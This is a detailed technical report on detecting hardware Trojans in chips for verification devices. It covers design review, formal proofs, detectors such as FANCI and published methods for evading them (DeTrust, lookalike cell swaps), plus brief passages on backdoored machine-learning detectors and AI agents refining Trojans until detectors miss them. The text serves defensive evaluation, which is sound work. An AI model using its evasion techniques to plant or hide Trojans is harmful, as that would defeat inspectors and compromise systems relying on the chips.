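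Some hardware Trojans work by changing a chip's timing. Every signal has to get through its chain of gates before the next clock tick, and designers leave a margin for this. If a factory makes some of the gates slightly slower, it uses up the margin without changing what the circuit is supposed to compute. Ghandali, Becker and colleagues (2016), in *A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans*, slowed down paths through the circuit that very few inputs use. The chip makes an error only when it receives one of those inputs, and it contains no added logic for a laboratory to find.

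In *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (2014), Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues altered the doping of selected transistors to make a circuit sensitive to low voltage. When the supply voltage is 20% below normal, the Trojan takes effect with a probability of 0.001. They used the resulting errors to attack a chip design for the PRINCE cipher. If each run of the cipher is independent, a host who lowers the voltage and runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one error, and after 5,000 runs the chance is over 99%. A tester who runs it 50 times at the same voltage has only a 5% chance of seeing an error.

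The host could also try to glitch a chip that has no Trojan. But with a Trojan, the attacker has decided in advance where the error will occur, and a mild drop in voltage is enough to cause it. A sensor that reacts only to sharp drops might not detect a mild one.

The disturbance can also come from inside the chip. In *X-Attack* (2020), two separate circuits share one FPGA. The attacker controls one and uses it to cause errors in the other, which contains a Trojan. The errors activate the Trojan, which sends the secret straight to the output. The attacker therefore doesn't have to hit a particular step of the encryption or deduce the key from faulty results, both of which an ordinary fault attack on a cipher requires.

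A Trojan can also remove a protection. The power a chip draws may reveal its keys, so careful designers balance or randomise it. Becker and colleagues altered two gates in a circuit protected this way, which made its power consumption depend on the secret data again. In a simulation without noise, an attacker who knew about the change could identify the correct key with a correlation of over 0.99. The standard power attacks they tried worked no better than on the unaltered circuit, so a routine evaluation would have shown no difference. Ghandali, Moos and colleagues (2020), in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, added a trigger, so the leak appears only after the attacker activates the Trojan. Their target had a mathematical proof of security, but the proof applies only to the circuit as designed, which the manufactured circuit may not match.

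Evaluators often assign Trojans and glitches to separate teams, and both teams can miss these designs. Glitch tests on clean samples don't show how a later batch with slower gates will behave. The inspector should therefore pick the samples for glitch testing at random from the devices that will be installed. The team looking for Trojans should also test outside the normal range of voltage and temperature, and repeat each test often enough to catch an effect that appears once in a thousand tries.

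### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers built all of these Trojans. Most confirmed cases of tampering in the field involve something larger than a circuit inside a chip. King and colleagues recall that Russian agents intercepted typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and altered them to copy whatever the staff typed. Becker and colleagues mention the chip broker VisionTech, which US prosecutors charged in 2010 with selling counterfeits. Many of those chips were meant for systems such as train brakes and fighter jet radar. A Trojan could presumably enter the supply chain the same way.

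The best-documented dispute over a chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA for military and industrial use. The American company Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, designed it in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. Actel assured customers that nobody could read the configuration back from a programmed chip.

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, tried undocumented commands on the chip's test port and found one that required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day by measuring tiny variations in power consumption with a method they had patented. They estimated that this would have taken about 2,000 years with standard equipment. The key unlocked functions for reading out the configuration and rewriting protected memory. In a reply reproduced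 by Schneier (2012) in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, they stated that the key was the same in every chip of four product families.

Skorobogatov and Woods called this a deliberate backdoor because it was part of the chip's security scheme and they found traces of it in Actel's own design software. Microsemi said it was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in all shipped chips and could not be entered without the customer's passcode. According to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*, the company also said that no designed feature would let anyone bypass a user's security. The researchers replied that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer set a special fuse, which Actel had not told customers about. They also said they could extract the passcode.

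Another researcher, whom Schneier quotes, thought a debugging feature more likely, perhaps one that came with a design block Actel had bought from another company. He thought it highly improbable that the factory had added anything so complex. Some press reports blamed China, but Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and Woods never did. He adds that Microsemi has since confirmed that the two researchers had found the factory test interface.

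Both sides agree that the access exists and was part of the original design, but they disagree about the motive and about how well the shipped chips were protected. This is not a confirmed Trojan, since nobody has shown that anyone secretly altered the circuit. The motive makes little difference to an inspector, because a host with a ProASIC3 in a device on its premises could have read out the configuration, changed it and written it back either way. The chip had been on sale for seven years before anyone published the problem.

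In the most famous allegation, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in October 2018 that Chinese military agents had arranged for tiny extra chips to be added to server boards from the American company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had discovered them. All three companies denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and extended it in 2021, but did not produce one of the boards. The attack it described is technically possible, but the public evidence that it happened is weak.

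Two allegations of chip backdoors in 2025 followed a similar course. In March, the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Chinese manufacturer Espressif, consisting of 29 undocumented commands. Within days Tarlogic was calling them a hidden feature, and Espressif explained that they were for debugging. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied this, and the regulator published no technical evidence at the time.

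Anyone can buy a ProASIC3 or an ESP32 and repeat the experiments, and in both cases people soon stopped disputing whether the hidden functions existed and argued about what to call them. Outsiders could not settle the Supermicro and H20 allegations in the same way because they had no board or technical description to examine.

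## Checking the design before manufacture

An inspector negotiating over a verification device can ask to see the design files before a factory makes the chip, unlike the outsiders in the Supermicro and H20 disputes. The inspector would still have to find any Trojan among thousands of lines of code or millions of gates, and whoever put it there will have tried to make it look ordinary.

### What to ask for, and what a refusal costs

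To repeat the vendor's work, the evaluator needs the design code, the netlist, the layout, and a record of the software that produced each file from the one before, including version numbers and settings. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), who ran a contest in protecting chip layouts, tried their evaluation software with six versions of the same commercial layout tool and found that results can vary (*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*). An evaluator who runs the vendor's code through the wrong version may therefore get a layout with many harmless differences from the vendor's, and could easily overlook a Trojan among them.

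Vendors may refuse to hand over some of this, often to protect trade secrets. If the evaluator gets the netlist without the code, software can recover part of what the code would have shown. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering Tool Set for Functionality Recovery and Malicious Logic* describes tools that identify registers, reconstruct the control logic and trace data paths. The reconstruction lacks the designers' names and comments, so the evaluator still has to work out what each part is for. If the vendor supplies the code but withholds the netlist and layout, the evaluator can clear only the code. Extra gates added by the design software or an outside layout house would go unexamined, and a laboratory would later have no layout to compare the finished chip with.

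If the vendor withholds everything, the evaluator can only feed data into a closed device. In *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, Pintur (2025) tried this with purchased design blocks, running them on FPGAs with random data and measuring their power consumption. An activated Trojan measurably changed the power consumption, but random data were an impractical way to activate it.

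When a vendor keeps just one block secret, the evaluator can still study the wires around it. If neither the traffic nor the signing key can reach the block, and the block cannot affect the report, a Trojan inside it can do little, though it might still shut the device down. If the secret block handles the key, the evaluator should say that nobody has checked the most important part of the chip.

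### Reading the code and proving things about it

The simplest check is to read the code, and a published design lets both sides do so. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines one module of an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has made public. The module receives requests to configure the rest of the accelerator. One line of its code keeps the "ready" signal permanently on, so the module accepts every request, and the 50-bit request has no field to show who sent it. Whether this is dangerous depends on the rest of the chip, because the designers may have blocked unauthorised requests before they reach this module.

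Reading the code is less reliable against someone who wants to hide a change. The first Illinois backdoor made up less than 1% of its processor's design code, and to find it a reviewer would have had to check what each line was for.

For a formal proof, the evaluator writes a property, which is an exact statement about the circuit, and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. If it doesn't hold, the software can produce a sequence of inputs that violates the property. A completed proof covers the attacker's 64-bit pattern along with all the others, so nobody has to guess that pattern, and the result doesn't depend on how attentively someone reads the design.

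Verifying a large circuit completely is difficult because each additional storage bit can double the number of states the circuit may be in. Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, considered it computationally infeasible. A complete proof also needs a trustworthy model of what the whole chip should do, which may not exist. Evaluators therefore prove selected properties of selected blocks.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Suppose an evaluator proves that every hash leaving the hashing circuit is the correct hash of the data that entered it. The property would still hold for a box that does any of the following:

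- replaces the traffic with harmless data before it reaches the hashing circuit;
- sends some correct hashes slightly late, and so leaks the signing key through the delays;
- creates its signing keys from a small set that the host knows;
- stops producing hashes at all.

The evaluator could write a further property against each of these, but only after thinking of it. For example, a proof that Nvidia's module forwards each request to the right place could succeed without revealing that the module never checks who sent the request. The designer should therefore not be the only one to write the list of properties. The inspector can add properties about false reports, and the host can add some about leaks.

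### Following secret data through the gates

A Trojan could disguise the key in countless ways, so it is hard to list every output that the host would consider a leak. Information-flow tracking doesn't need such a list, because the evaluator labels the bits of the key as secret and software follows the labels through the circuit to see where they end up.

The rule for passing on a label depends on the type of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If one input is a secret bit and the other is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so nothing leaks. If the other input is 1, the output equals the secret bit and must carry its label. A cruder rule, which labels the output whenever any input has a label, is faster but raises more false alarms.

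The method also works in the other direction, to find what can influence an important decision. In the box on the data cable, the traffic should never affect which data go to the hashing circuit. If the software finds a path from the traffic to that choice, the evaluator has found a possible trigger without knowing the pattern.

The key must affect one output, the signature, so the evaluator has to make an exception for it. A Trojan could use that exception to leak the key, much as a rigged sensor could have hidden a silo's location in valid signatures. The labels also follow only the 0s and 1s in the design, so they would not reveal that the finished chip's power consumption depends on the key.

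### Searching for logic that almost never matters

A Trojan with a rare trigger does nothing nearly all the time, and several tools search for logic that behaves this way. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, introduced one called UCI, for "unused circuit identification". If one signal feeds into another and the two are equal in every test, the circuit between them has acted like a plain wire, so UCI reports it as suspicious. In the box, a hidden switch between real and harmless data would always pass on the real traffic during testing, so UCI would flag it. But this depends on how the attacker builds the switch. Zhang and colleagues recount that two groups soon showed how to build Trojans that contain no such pair of signals.

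FANCI, a tool from Columbia University, needs no tests. It estimates how much each wire can influence the wires it feeds. The control value of an input is the fraction of rows in the circuit's truth table where flipping that input changes the output. (A truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs.)

Zhang and colleagues give a small example. A sound circuit outputs 1 when two data wires, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are both 1. A Trojan adds two trigger wires, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and when both are 1 the circuit ignores *d*₁:

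*f* = *d*₂ AND (*d*₁ OR (*t*₁ AND *t*₂))

With four inputs, the truth table has 16 rows.

| Input | Flipping it changes the output when | Rows | Control value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | *t*₂ = 1, *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| *t*₂ | *t*₁ = 1, *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| *d*₁ | *d*₂ = 1, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are not both 1 | 6 | 0.375 |
| *d*₂ | *d*₁ = 1, or *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both 1 | 10 | 0.625 |

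The trigger wires already have the lowest values, and the gap widens quickly as the trigger gets longer. With 64 trigger wires instead of two, each has a control value of 1/2^65, or about 3 × 10^−20. The 2^66 rows are too many to list, so FANCI checks a sample. In a sample of 32,768 rows, changing one of these wires would almost certainly never change the output, so FANCI would report the wire, even though the long trigger makes the Trojan hard to find by testing.

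*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 contest in which research groups from several continents tried to get backdoors past FANCI. The defenders had about three days for all the designs and spent roughly an hour on each interpreting the results by hand. They found every stealthy backdoor, including one with a 66-bit trigger, but only a few of the frequently active ones, and missed, for example, one that the reset signal switched on. FANCI ignores frequently active backdoors by design because ordinary testing should catch them, so an evaluator needs both FANCI and ordinary testing.

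The contest also exposed a weakness in FANCI. A chip computes in steps, one per clock tick, and holds intermediate results in storage cells, where FANCI usually stopped its analysis. One team put a storage cell between almost every pair of complex gates in the critical parts of its design. The defenders could see immediately that something was wrong with the design but had trouble working out what the backdoor did.

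### DeTrust and the replies to it

*DeTrust* presents a general method for disguising Trojans that exploits this weakness. The Trojan makes small comparisons and combines the results over several clock ticks, instead of comparing all 64 bits in one step. A block with four trigger wires can give each of them a control value of up to 1/8, which is quite normal for legitimate logic. The method also merges parts of the trigger with logic that the chip needs, which defeats VeriTrust, a tool that looks for inputs with no effect on the chip's normal function during testing.

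Zhang and colleagues put one such Trojan into each of five circuits of about 10,000 to 143,000 gates. Each Trojan needed 148 to 184 gates. The Trojans' wires scored around 0.1, but FANCI's developers had suggested treating only values below 0.001 as suspicious. FANCI could find the Trojans if the evaluator raised the threshold far enough, but it then flagged between 30.8% and 44.1% of the harmless wires as well. In a design with 10,000 wires, the highest rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms, which would take one engineer about nine weeks to check at five minutes each.

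In a second experiment, they disguised ten known Trojans in an open processor design and ran 12 test programs. None of the programs activated a Trojan, and after all 12 had run, neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any of the Trojans. With fewer than four programs, the tools did flag some, but only because they also flagged far more legitimate logic.

The obvious fix is to extend the analysis over several clock ticks, so that the small comparisons add up to a large one again. Zhang and colleagues show that this works on a small example but requires a great deal of computation on a large chip. The evaluator doesn't know how many ticks the trigger covers and must try every possibility, while the truth tables grow exponentially. When the analysis covers many ticks, honest inputs also have little influence, so false alarms increase.

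They suggest narrowing the search instead. The evaluator first picks the critical parts, then uses information-flow checks to find everything that can affect them, and runs the intensive analysis only there. This would suit the box on the data cable, whose critical parts are the path from the traffic to the hashing circuit, the signing circuit and the key generator. It is harder for a general-purpose processor, where almost any part can affect any other.

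Other researchers responded with new detectors. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) presented HaTCh and tested it on Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection, and on more sophisticated ones. But *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2016) argued that success on public examples is weak evidence, because an attacker can design something that isn't in the collection. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this, pointing out that just listing the code that no test has executed catches many of the Trust-Hub Trojans. An evaluator should therefore ask how a detector performed against people who knew how it worked and were trying to beat it.

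### The software that turns code into a layout

All these checks are useless if the software builds a different design from the one the evaluator examined. *Malicious LUT* (2016) demonstrates this on an FPGA. An equivalence checker is a program that proves that two versions of a design, such as the code and the netlist, compute the same thing. The Trojan in *Malicious LUT* matches the code in every such comparison until the last step, when the layout software writes the file that configures the chip. The design process itself triggers the payload, which is always active from then on, so even a perfect simulation of every earlier version would find nothing.

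The evaluator should therefore check the last file as well as the first. The last file is the configuration file for an FPGA and the layout for an ordinary chip. Software can extract a netlist from the layout, and an equivalence checker can compare it with the code the evaluator has approved. The evaluator then has to trust the extraction software and the checker instead of the layout software. It helps if these programs come from a different company than the layout software and run on a computer that neither the host nor the vendor has touched, because an attacker would then have to tamper with two unrelated products in a coordinated way.

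### A contest over 7-nanometre layouts

A dishonest factory can easily add a Trojan to a layout that has none if the layout leaves room for extra gates and wires. Designers can try to remove that room before they send the layout to the factory. Knechtel and colleagues tested how well this works by having one group protect layouts while another tried to insert Trojans.

Four competing blue teams, totalling 23 chip designers, defended the layouts against a red team of three specialists in hardware security and chip design. The layouts used a 7-nanometre technology and commercial design software, and included five ciphers and SHA-256, a hash function that a box on a data cable might well use.

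In the qualifying round, the organisers measured how much space and wiring capacity an attacker could exploit. In the final round, they inserted various Trojans. The blue teams could upload a layout and get back a score and infected versions of the layout, so they could see how the attack had succeeded and try again.

The rules kept the defences realistic by requiring protected layouts to have no timing errors and to meet every manufacturing rule. Neither side could use fillers (inert cells that plug gaps) or spares (unused gates kept for late repairs), because the organisers thought these made both attack and defence trivial.

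In the contest, the red team kept finding ways to insert Trojans, and even highly optimised layouts retained some exploitable weaknesses. The blue teams knew an attack was coming and received repeated feedback on it, advantages that most chip designers lack. An inspector should therefore assume that a factory can fit a small Trojan into almost any layout. The contest also covered only Trojans that add logic, so it did not test dopant Trojans, which need no extra space.

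The organisers have published their layouts, Trojans and scoring software, so an evaluator with the necessary commercial licences could attack the layout of a verification device in the same way. If these attacks fail, a factory would probably need more effort or skill to succeed, but the attacks can't show that the finished chip is free of Trojans.

### AI reviewers and AI attackers

Much of this work is slow and repetitive, so it is attractive to automate with AI. When Hasan and colleagues examined Nvidia's module, a system of AI agents did most of the work. It listed what needed protection, described how someone might misuse the module, planned the tests and wrote the code to run them in simulation. Of 31 test requests, 30 reached other parts of the accelerator without any check on the sender, and the simulation flagged them as violations. The other went to an unused address.

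This result is useful, but 30 out of 31 is not a detection rate, because the tests confirmed the same weakness 30 times. The module accepts every request, and nobody had tried to hide that. Hasan and colleagues also survey dozens of other AI tools, including some that write properties for formal proofs and some that track information flow, but they don't report how often such tools find a deliberately hidden Trojan. An inspector could measure this directly by planting Trojans in copies of the device's design, including some disguised by the *DeTrust* method, and counting how many the tools find and how many false alarms they raise.

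AI reviewers can also report flaws that don't exist. Hasan and colleagues insist that findings need support from simulation or proof, and that a property written by AI is useful only if it runs correctly and restricts what the design may do. Hardware hacking competitions are a good model. According to *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), participants may have to provide the name of the faulty module, the property it violates, and the sequence of inputs that triggers the fault. If an AI reviewer has to do the same, the host and the inspector can each run the sequence to check the finding.

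Other tools use machine learning to classify the gates in a netlist as clean or suspicious. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) compares methods for explaining these classifiers' decisions. An inspector who accuses a state of cheating will need an explanation, because a suspicion score alone would not be convincing. The classifier could also contain a backdoor. *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* describes one that makes a detector miss a Trojan whenever a chosen input is present, with a 100% success rate. The inspector should therefore not accept a pre-trained detector from the host or the chip's designer.

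AI can help attackers too. Hasan and colleagues note that language models are already good at writing chip design code, and a backdoor like those from Illinois needs very little code. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers can also run FANCI themselves, because it doesn't depend on the evaluator's secret tests. An AI agent could presumably write a Trojan, run the detector on it and revise it until it is no longer flagged. The attacker would still need access to the design, but might no longer need help from an experienced chip designer. Evaluators can respond by keeping some of their tests and detectors secret, but this gives the host less opportunity to check them.

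## Checking the finished chips

After the inspector approves a layout, someone at the factory that makes the chips could still alter a mask or swap a few gates. Evaluators can look for such changes in finished chips in several ways. The cheap methods miss many Trojans, but they leave the chip usable, so evaluators can test every device. The most thorough method is to take a chip apart and examine it under an electron microscope, which requires days of work and destroys the chip.

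### Functional tests

Factories routinely test their chips before shipping them. Test equipment feeds in patterns of data and compares the output with the expected result, mainly to find manufacturing defects such as a wire stuck at 0. Designers connect the chip's storage cells into a scan chain, which lets the equipment reach circuits deep inside the chip by writing and reading the value in each cell.

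Engineers design these tests to catch accidental defects. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that engineers derive the test patterns from the Trojan-free design, typically for a specific type of defect. The patterns are therefore not meant to exercise circuitry that an attacker has added. *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Jain, Zhou and Guin, 2021) adds that the factory often runs the tests itself. It then knows the patterns and can choose a trigger that none of them contains. An inspector who retests the chips with secret patterns removes this advantage, but still has almost no chance of guessing a 64-bit trigger.

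Functional tests do catch Trojans that always produce wrong answers, and they cost so little that the inspector can run them on every device.

### Power and timing compared with known-good chips

A Trojan's transistors draw a little power even before the Trojan is triggered, and any gate attached to an existing wire slightly slows the signals on that wire. Agrawal and colleagues (2007) proposed an early method for detecting Trojans by their effect on power. The evaluator measures a few chips, takes them apart to confirm that they match the design, and uses their measurements as a fingerprint. Statistical tests then compare the remaining chips, which stay intact, with the fingerprint.

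In simulations, this method detected Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. The first Illinois backdoor would fall within that range in its original processor, but it would be about a hundred times too small to detect in a processor with a billion gates. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design chips differently, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

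The main obstacle is that no two chips are exactly alike. If clean chips differ by 5% in power consumption and a Trojan adds 0.01%, the Trojan's effect is 500 times smaller than the normal variation. Repeating the measurement averages out instrument noise but not the differences between chips, so some newer methods compare parts of the same chip. Jain and colleagues describe one that divides the circuit into segments that should draw equal power. A Trojan makes up a larger share of one segment than of the whole chip, and much of the variation between chips cancels out.

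Fingerprinting also depends on having reference chips without Trojans. If the factory has put the same Trojan in every chip and the laboratory fails to recognise it, the fingerprint will include the Trojan and every altered chip will pass. The analogue trigger that Yang and colleagues built draws so little power that it would be hard to find even with Trojan-free reference chips.

### Ring oscillators on the chip

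Designers can also build the measuring instruments into the chip. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. Each inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so the signal never settles and keeps going round. With *N* inverters that each take a time *t* to switch, the frequency is

*F* = 1 / (2*Nt*)

Switching takes longer when the supply voltage drops. A Trojan near the ring draws current, which lowers the local voltage a little and slows the ring. Many rings spread across the chip give the evaluator a rough map of where the extra current flows.

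Measuring the frequency is easy. A ring of 41 inverters that each take 10 trillionths of a second runs at about 1.2 GHz. If a Trojan slows it by 0.1%, a counter will register about 1,200 fewer cycles in a millisecond. Telling this slowdown from ordinary manufacturing differences is much harder, because those differences can easily be larger.

Pintur developed a statistical method for this at the University of Waterloo and tested it on 28-nanometre technology. It classified every clean and every altered device correctly. It did not require activating the Trojan, unlike the random search for a trigger in the same thesis. But the test used only one benchmark Trojan, so the result doesn't show how small a Trojan the rings can detect, or whether they would detect one built to evade them.

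The factory also makes the rings. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* warns that a factory could alter any added detection circuit so that it never reports the Trojan. For example, the factory could rig the counter to return a normal frequency. An inspector who suspects the factory should therefore check the rings and counters of some chips under a microscope before relying on the readings from the others.

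### Looking inside an intact chip

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an evaluator can shine an infrared laser through the back of a chip while it is running. The reflected light varies with the electrical activity at that spot. Jain and colleagues describe how Stern and colleagues used this to find the storage cells of a Trojan:

1. They ran the chip normally and mapped every spot that switched at the clock frequency, which revealed all the storage cells.
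2. They sent alternating 1s and 0s through the scan chain and made a second map, which showed only the cells in the chain.
3. They looked for cells that appeared in the first map but not in the second.

A factory that adds storage cells for a Trojan has good reason to leave them out of the scan chain, because extra cells there would make the chip fail its tests. The method doesn't require the evaluator to know what the chip does, but it can't find a Trojan without storage cells, such as an analogue one or one that compares 64 wires in a single step. Jain and colleagues concluded that efficient and accurate ways to detect these two kinds were still lacking. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses another laser technique, which images the logic states inside a chip, to look for dormant Trojans. Ashok and Chandrakasan (2022) instead image the magnetic field of a working chip and analyse the pictures with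 a neural network.

X-rays can show the structure of an intact chip in three dimensions. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators. *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV* (2024) puts their best resolution at under 10 nanometres, but the available beam strength limits either the resolution or the area that can be imaged.

Few inspectors could send their devices to a synchrotron, and laboratory instruments are slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, although less than two hours would have given comparable images. If the circuitry is 10 micrometres deep, a square millimetre contains more than 8,000 regions of that size, and scanning them all would take nearly two years even at two hours each.

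Commercial X-ray instruments usually resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. This is far too coarse to show individual gates, but enough to show an extra piece of silicon or an antenna inside the package. The inspector could X-ray every device, and would also have a good chance of noticing a substituted chip with a different internal arrangement.

### Taking a chip apart

A modern chip has its transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. Small vertical pieces of metal called vias connect one layer to the next. In *SoK*, a review of 187 papers, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) describe how laboratories recover a circuit from such a chip. In outline, the work goes as follows:

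1. **Open the package.** Laboratories usually dissolve plastic packages in acid. They may also cut one sample straight through to learn what each layer consists of and how thick it is.
2. **Remove the layers.** They take off one layer at a time with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat, and the operator has to stop at the right depth, since going too far destroys the next layer.
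3. **Take the images.** A scanning electron microscope can see only a small part of a layer at once, so it takes a grid of overlapping pictures.
4. **Align them.** Software joins the pictures into one large image per layer, corrects distortions and lines up the layers with each other. To check for Trojans, the evaluator also has to line up the images with the layout.
5. **Identify and compare.** Software recognises the gates, wires and vias, and flags anything that differs from the layout.
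6. **Recover the circuit.** If the evaluator has no layout or wants an independent check, software traces the connections and produces a netlist, which the evaluator can compare with the approved one.

An error in one step carries over into the next. For example, residue from polishing can distort an image, and the software may then miss a wire and produce a circuit with a broken connection. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that even then people have to correct the software's output.

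### Forty changes in four chips

Comparing a chip with a layout can be much simpler than recovering the whole circuit. Designers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each contain a gate or another small function. A laboratory can grind and etch the chip from the back to the bottom layer, then photograph only the cells. Jain and colleagues describe an early system of this kind, Vashistha and colleagues' Trojan Scanner, which used machine learning to compare the cells in microscope images with those in a trusted layout.

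*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such a comparison works on four complete chips from successive generations of technology. Because the red team could not alter finished chips, it changed their layouts instead, adding four cells and replacing six in each. The blue team then had to find the differences between each chip and its layout without knowing where they were.

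| Chip generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. False alarms take fairly little time to check. On the 28-nanometre chip, an analyst would have to look at 367 flagged cells to find the seven real changes, which would take about 12 hours at two minutes each. The three misses matter more, because an attacker may need to change only a few cells.

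Added cells were easier to find than replaced ones because the layout shows inert filler where they sit, so any vias there are suspicious. To find a replaced cell, the software has to detect that it looks slightly different from other cells with the same label. Dirt makes both tasks harder. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

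Two features of the experiment limit what an inspector can conclude from it. The comparison covered only the cells, so it would miss a Trojan that reroutes the wiring above them without changing any cell. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas an attacker could pick ones that are hard to see.

### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to find out which replacements an attacker would choose. To separate the effect of poor images from the similarity of the cells themselves, they aligned up to 50 examples of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which gave a clean pattern for each type.

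They then compared cells of equal width but different function. The score for each pair is the share of vias that have no match in the other cell:

score = 1 − (matched vias / all vias in both cells)

For example, two types of OR gate had 16 vias in total, of which 12 matched, giving a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the two patterns are identical. The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older generations but only 0.50 at 28 nanometres, where five pairs scored 0. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair.

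Most of the cells that look alike have opposite functions. One common pair is an inverter and a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in a 28-nanometre design of the Ibex processor, without changing the wiring, and the processor then gave every program full privileges. They did not have this version manufactured, but public images of the same cells indicate that a laboratory could not see the difference.

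Sharper images would not solve this, because the vias are in the same places. Exposing the lowest metal layer instead would also show little or no difference between opposites. A laboratory could in principle distinguish them by their dopants, but doing so for a whole chip would cost much more.

A functional test could expose this Trojan more easily because the Trojan is always on. The inspector only has to run a program that tries to read protected memory. To add a trigger, an attacker would have to replace many more cells, which would make the Trojan easier to see.

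Designers can also avoid the problem by leaving out the cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs, the processor's area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The inspector has to ask for the exclusion before manufacture and can check it by searching the netlist for the excluded types.

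The improved method also found all the changes in the original experiment, with fewer false alarms in three of the four chips. It performed worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright spots for vias. To measure a laboratory's real detection rate, an inspector could secretly alter copies of the layout, as the red team did, but include lookalike cells among the changes.

### The distance to today's chips

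Factories introduced 28-nanometre technology around 2010, and they now make leading AI chips with processes sold under names such as "4 nanometres" and "3 nanometres". Published research has not kept up. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that dealt with recovering circuits from chips and stated which technology they examined. Most covered 180 to 28 nanometres, and only four covered 22 nanometres or less. Even for the older technologies, nobody had established an error-free method.

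Commercial laboratories and intelligence agencies may be able to do more than they publish, but an inspector can't assume they can without testing it. Published results are also hard to confirm. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers, partly because few researchers had released their tools or data.

Large chips also take a long time to image. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. An H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, so at that rate a single layer would take one microscope 3.4 years. Smaller features also need smaller pixels. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the time to almost 14 years.

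For many verification devices, the designer can avoid this. A box that hashes traffic or signs a power meter's readings may not need the newest technology. A small chip made at 65 or 90 nanometres is much easier to examine. A counter inside an AI chip, however, has to use the same technology as the rest of the chip.

### How many chips to destroy

Taking a chip apart makes it unusable, so an inspector can only do this to a sample and infer from it whether the remaining chips are clean. Ashok and Chandrakasan point out that a clever attacker may therefore alter only part of a batch.

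The formula for spot checks on hashes also applies to chips. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is altered, *n* random samples include at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of chips altered | Chance with 20 samples | Chance with 300 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 2,995 |
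| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 29,956 |

A single altered chip among 10,000 will usually go undetected. At 36 hours each, even the 299 samples in the second row would take one microscope about 15 months, or ten microscopes about six weeks.

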